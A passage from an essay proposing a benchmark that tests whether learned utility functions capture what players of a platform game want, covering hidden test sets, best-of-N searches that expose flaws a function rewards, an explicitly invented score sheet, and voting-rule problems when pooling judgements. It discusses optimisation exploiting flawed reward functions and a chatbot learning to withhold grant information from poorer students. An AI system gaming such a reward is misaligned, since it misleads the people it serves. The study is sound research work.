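Finally, the test levels and the judgements would stay secret. Weaknesses of earlier Atari evaluations included having no hidden test set and letting developers who knew the games build useful strategies into their programs, according to AI Engineer's summary of a 2025 conference talk by Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 that only the organisers run and 55 for competitions, according to *Schema* (2026). For a similar reason, *RewardBench 2* uses new prompts collected from people instead of reusing ones from other tests.

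### Five kinds of item

The first kind of pair compares examples of ordinary play, such as a quick run through a level and a slow one. These pairs are easy to collect, and they show whether the function has learned anything.

The second kind concerns the loss of a life at several odds. With the values used so far (10 points for clearing a gap, −2 for the progress lost in a fall, and 4 for the safe route), each gap has a break-even value for a life. A player who values a life at more than this should take the safe route.

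| Chance of clearing the gap | Break-even value of a life |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3 |
| 80% | 18 |
| 90% | 48 |
| 95% | 108 |

If a player takes the safe route when the jump succeeds 80% of the time, but jumps when it succeeds 90% of the time, they value a life at between 18 and 48 points, assuming they care only about the average outcome. The learned function should also switch from the safe route to the jump somewhere between 80% and 90%. To judge these risky choices, people would need to see the odds or a representative set of attempts, because a single clip of a successful jump doesn't show the risk. The benchmark would also need trades without risk, such as a life for a guaranteed 6 points, to separate the value of a life from a dislike of gambling.

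The third kind is about pausing. In one pair, a player loses a hopeless game in the first clip and leaves it paused forever in the second. In another, the player pauses for a few seconds and then plays well in the first clip, and carries on and dies in the second. Many people would presumably accept the short pause and reject the endless one. A function that penalises every pause would get the second pair wrong.

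The fourth kind shows someone exploiting a bug, as Mario did when he stomped on a Goomba that was above him. Some judges will call this clever and others cheating. If 55% of them approve, it makes little sense to mark a function wrong for siding with the other 45%, so the organisers would report how the judges split and leave these pairs out of the main score. They could also ask separately which clip was more enjoyable and which showed fairer play. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give a similar example in which most users would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted stories, though an answer that also weighed legal and moral considerations might differ.

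For the last kind, the organisers search for the trajectories that the submitted function rates highest. They show judges each one next to a recording of a person playing the same stretch and ask which is better. Every entry needs new judgements because each function has its own flaws. With 100 trajectories and three judges for each, an entry needs 300 judgements.

The organisers would repeat the search at several sizes, because a small search can miss a flaw. Suppose one in every 1,000 random trajectories exploits a flaw in the learned function and so scores higher than any legitimate one. A search that keeps the highest-scoring of *N* random trajectories finds the flaw with probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ. This probability is 1% for 10 trajectories, 10% for 100, 63% for 1,000 and almost 100% for 10,000, so a benchmark that stopped at 100 would usually pass the flawed function.

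Language model researchers call this kind of search best-of-*N* selection. *Whether or Where?* (2026) describes earlier work on cases with a single peak, where a larger *N* improves the results up to a point and then makes them worse. Running the search with several budgets would show roughly where the peak is. In levels where the organisers set the goal, they could run the same search on the true score for comparison. If people dislike those results too, the problem may be the search or the goal the organisers chose.

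### Baselines and an invented score sheet

A score means little until we know what a trivial method would get. The benchmark would therefore include these baselines:

- chance, a function that gives every trajectory a random number;
- staying alive, which counts only how long the character survives and would reveal whether the game rewards survival by itself;
- progress only, which counts the distance covered towards the exit;
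- a learnfun-style method;
- imitation, which scores a trajectory by how likely the recorded players would have been to produce it;
- a language model that reads the rules and the players' goal in words but sees no recordings.

The figures in the following score sheet are invented. The first three columns give agreement with the judges. The last two give the share of search results that the judges found at least as good as the human recording, when the search tried 10 and 10,000 trajectories respectively.

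| Function | Ordinary play | Loss of a life | Pausing | Search, 10 | Search, 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Staying alive | 57% | 69% | 12% | 9% | 3% |
| Progress only | 84% | 31% | 52% | 38% | 22% |
| Learnfun-style | 74% | 35% | 24% | 27% | 9% |
| Imitation | 71% | 58% | 66% | 30% | 41% |
| Rules in words | 88% | 85% | 90% | 46% | 61% |
| Entry A | 91% | 62% | 78% | 47% | 19% |
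| Entry B | 85% | 83% | 86% | 44% | 58% |

If 80% of the judged pairs show ordinary play and the other two kinds make up 10% each, Entry A matches the judges on 87% of all pairs and Entry B on 85%. Entry A would have the higher average, even though it does little better than imitation when a life is at stake. The difference is much clearer in a large search. The two entries look alike with 10 trajectories, but with 10,000 the judges accept only 19% of those Entry A rates highest, compared with 58% for Entry B.

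Entry B does almost as well as the model that was given the rules. This would be a good result if Entry B inferred those rules from the recordings, but it might have inferred that lives matter from its general knowledge of games. To check, the organisers could rerun the method without the recordings, or with recordings of the players who were paid to avoid coins.

### A goal that somebody else set

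Passing all these checks would show only that a method can infer a certain kind of goal. A player paid to win has a goal that fits in one sentence, stays the same throughout the session, is the same for everyone in the group and depends only on what happens in the game. Goals outside games are seldom like this. Shah, Wild and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to buy a diamond necklace without realising that she would then be unable to pay the rent. A human assistant would probably mention the rent, even though it was not part of her request.

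P. preferred games because their goals are clear. P. argued that in most written tasks, an AI system could make up plausible nonsense about the consequences of its actions and nobody would know, whereas it couldn't raise a game score that way. This is an advantage only in sessions where the organisers set the goal. When people play as they like, the benchmark again depends on their judgements.

Beth Barnes, who was running an AI evaluation project when P. made the proposal, agreed that such a benchmark could help get academics to work on the problem, but didn't expect advanced AI to go wrong through an inability to learn human values. P. answered that a system may have knowledge of human values in its model of the world without having it in a form that a program could safely maximise.

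The proposed benchmark could help settle this disagreement. Barnes's view suggests that a capable language model would do well on the judged pairs, perhaps without any recordings. P.'s view suggests that the same model's scores would become unreliable when a program searched for the trajectories the model rated highest. If a model did well on both tests, there would be less reason for P.'s worry, at least for games. If it did well on the pairs but badly under heavy search, Barnes and P. would both be partly right.

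### Judging, acting and being well served

What a person approves of, what they do and what help they want can differ, so a utility function could predict one of them well and the others badly. For example, a player who watches two clips might say that the safe route was better play, but then jump at the next gap because jumping is more fun, and be annoyed if an assistant stopped them.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people who compare replies to train chatbots usually answer a narrow question, such as how well a reply follows the instructions. They aren't saying what would be good for the user overall, or what they themselves would want. A judge who picks the better of two Mario clips is likewise answering a question about Mario play.

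P.'s harder version suggests a way to measure the difference. After the test on judged pairs, a program could use the frozen function to help the same players on new levels, and the players could then say whether they would want its help again. A program whose function counts only progress would rush through the level for the player, which might please someone who is stuck but spoil the game for someone who is enjoying it. If the functions that agreed best with the judges also gave the most welcome help, the test on pairs could stand in for the more demanding test with players. Otherwise, a high score on the pairs would be little evidence of how well the function serves anyone.

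### When people disagree

So far, each function has had to match one player or a group who agree. Developers usually pool answers from many people and fit one function to all of them, with no record of who gave which answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects the answers but that the program cannot observe. They prove that fitting the usual Bradley–Terry model to such data ranks the options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to another option.

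Suppose that, at the usual gap, 60% of players don't care about lives and 40% value a life at 20 points. The jump is then worth 5.2 points to the first group and −2.8 to the second, while the safe route is worth 4 to everyone. If all players choose what they prefer, 60% choose the jump and the pooled function ranks it first. But the jump's average value is 0.6 × 5.2 − 0.4 × 2.8 = 2 points, half the safe route's.

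Siththaranjan and colleagues give a more serious example. A company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for the majority, but poorer students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

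More votes wouldn't solve this. If the cautious 40% valued a life at 4 points instead of 20, they would still choose the safe route, so the votes would be the same. But the jump would then be worth 3.6 to them and 4.56 on average, more than the safe route. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from anonymous comparisons alone. Averaging also assumes that a point means the same to every player. And giving more weight to strong feelings isn't always right, since it can let the most extreme people decide for everyone.

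The choice of clips can also change the result. Suppose the organisers add a second, slightly slower recording of the safe route, and everyone ranks it just below the first.

| Option | Share preferring it to each of the others | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Jump | 60% and 60% | 60% |
| Safe route | 40% (to the jump) and 100% (to the slower copy) | 70% |
| Slower safe route | 40% (to the jump) and 0% (to the faster copy) | 20% |

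If the judges see every pair equally often, the safe route now comes first, even though nobody has changed their mind about jumping. The players who favour the jump could return it to first place by pretending to prefer the slower copy to the faster one, which would cut the safe route's average to 40%.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that near-copies are especially common with language models, which can word the same answer in many ways. They also say that Borda count tends to favour broadly acceptable answers over ones that some people love and others hate. Developers often replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the function. This produces a different rule, called Copeland, which ranks options by how many pairwise contests they win. The jump would come first under Copeland with or without the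 extra copy, and the data would no longer show that 40% of people prefer the safe route.

A benchmark that reports one pooled number therefore uses a voting rule, even if its designers didn't intend it to. Keeping each judge's answers separate would avoid this. It would also let the organisers test how well the function learned from one player's recordings predicts another player's judgements. If it predicts both players' judgements equally well, the program may have learned the game but nothing particular to the first player. This test would be informative only if the players wanted different things.

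When nobody has recorded who made each judgement, a program can at least detect that people disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues' method, distributional preference learning, gives each option a range of possible utilities instead of one number. They tested it on comparisons of chatbot replies, half made by people judging helpfulness and half by people judging harmlessness. In one version of the method, the options themselves explained 89% of the variation in utility when all the data concerned helpfulness, 77% when all of it concerned harmlessness, and 53% for the mixture. The lower figure for the mixture correctly indicated that information was missing.

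An ordinary reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful reply higher for 25% of a set of prompts written to trick chatbots into misbehaving. A more cautious version of the new method, which scored each reply by the low end of its range, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. At the gap, the same rule would select the safe route, because the jump is very bad for some players.

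### Are preferences the right thing to learn?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the aim of matching preferences, whether one person's or a group's. They argue, in part, that utility functions would describe people badly even if people made no systematic mistakes. A reward added up step by step can't easily express a wish that extends over time, such as keeping a promise, unless each state includes the relevant history. People also can't rank some options. Someone choosing between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom may have no answer to which is better.

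Their deeper objection is that people construct preferences from values and reasons. A preference only ranks one option above another, so a program that doesn't know the reasons behind it can't tell how the person would judge something new. For example, a player who avoids pits might want to save lives, to finish without a mistake, or to look competent in front of a friend. All of these are reasons to avoid every pit, but they lead to different choices when taking a hidden shortcut loses a life that nobody will see. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several separate standards, weighs these against each other where possible, and then acts.

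Preferences also change as people learn, reflect, take up new ways of life, and adapt to the options they have, even under oppressive conditions. A program that serves someone's present preferences might have helped to shape them. Some preferences, such as a wish to hurt somebody, are unacceptable. IEAI (2026), a research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, similarly distinguishes what people prefer from what they need, and notes that most widely used AI systems rest on the assumption that following preferences is enough.

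Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each system with standards that fit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on. A general assistant would be held to the ideal of a good assistant, so it wouldn't assume it knows what the person wants, would leave hard choices to them, and would refuse to harm others. It would still have to learn each user's preferences, but it would treat them as information for helping the user, not as a target to maximise.

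This approach still needs testing. One route that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest is to train assistants on people's judgements of what a good assistant would do. If that training produces a function that scores behaviour, researchers can search for its flaws in the same way. The only change would be the question the judges answer, such as whether a good assistant would have taken the jump on the player's behalf.

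They also accept that a single reward function can be adequate in narrow settings where people will trade one value against another, such as buying groceries, planning a trip or doing maths homework. A platform game is such a setting. A high score on the benchmark would therefore be evidence about this kind of task, and their arguments are good reasons not to generalise from it to a person's life as a whole.

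A low score can tell us more. If a method can't work out from hours of play that people mind losing lives, when the goal is simple and every consequence is on the screen, it would be rash to trust it with goals that are harder to see. But we would first have to rule out that the program couldn't follow the game. A model trained mostly on text might misread an unfamiliar platform game and still understand people well in conversation. The organisers could check by telling the model the rules and the players' goal in words. If it still gets the pairs wrong, it may not have understood the clips, but if it now gets them right, it could follow the game and had failed to infer what the players wanted.
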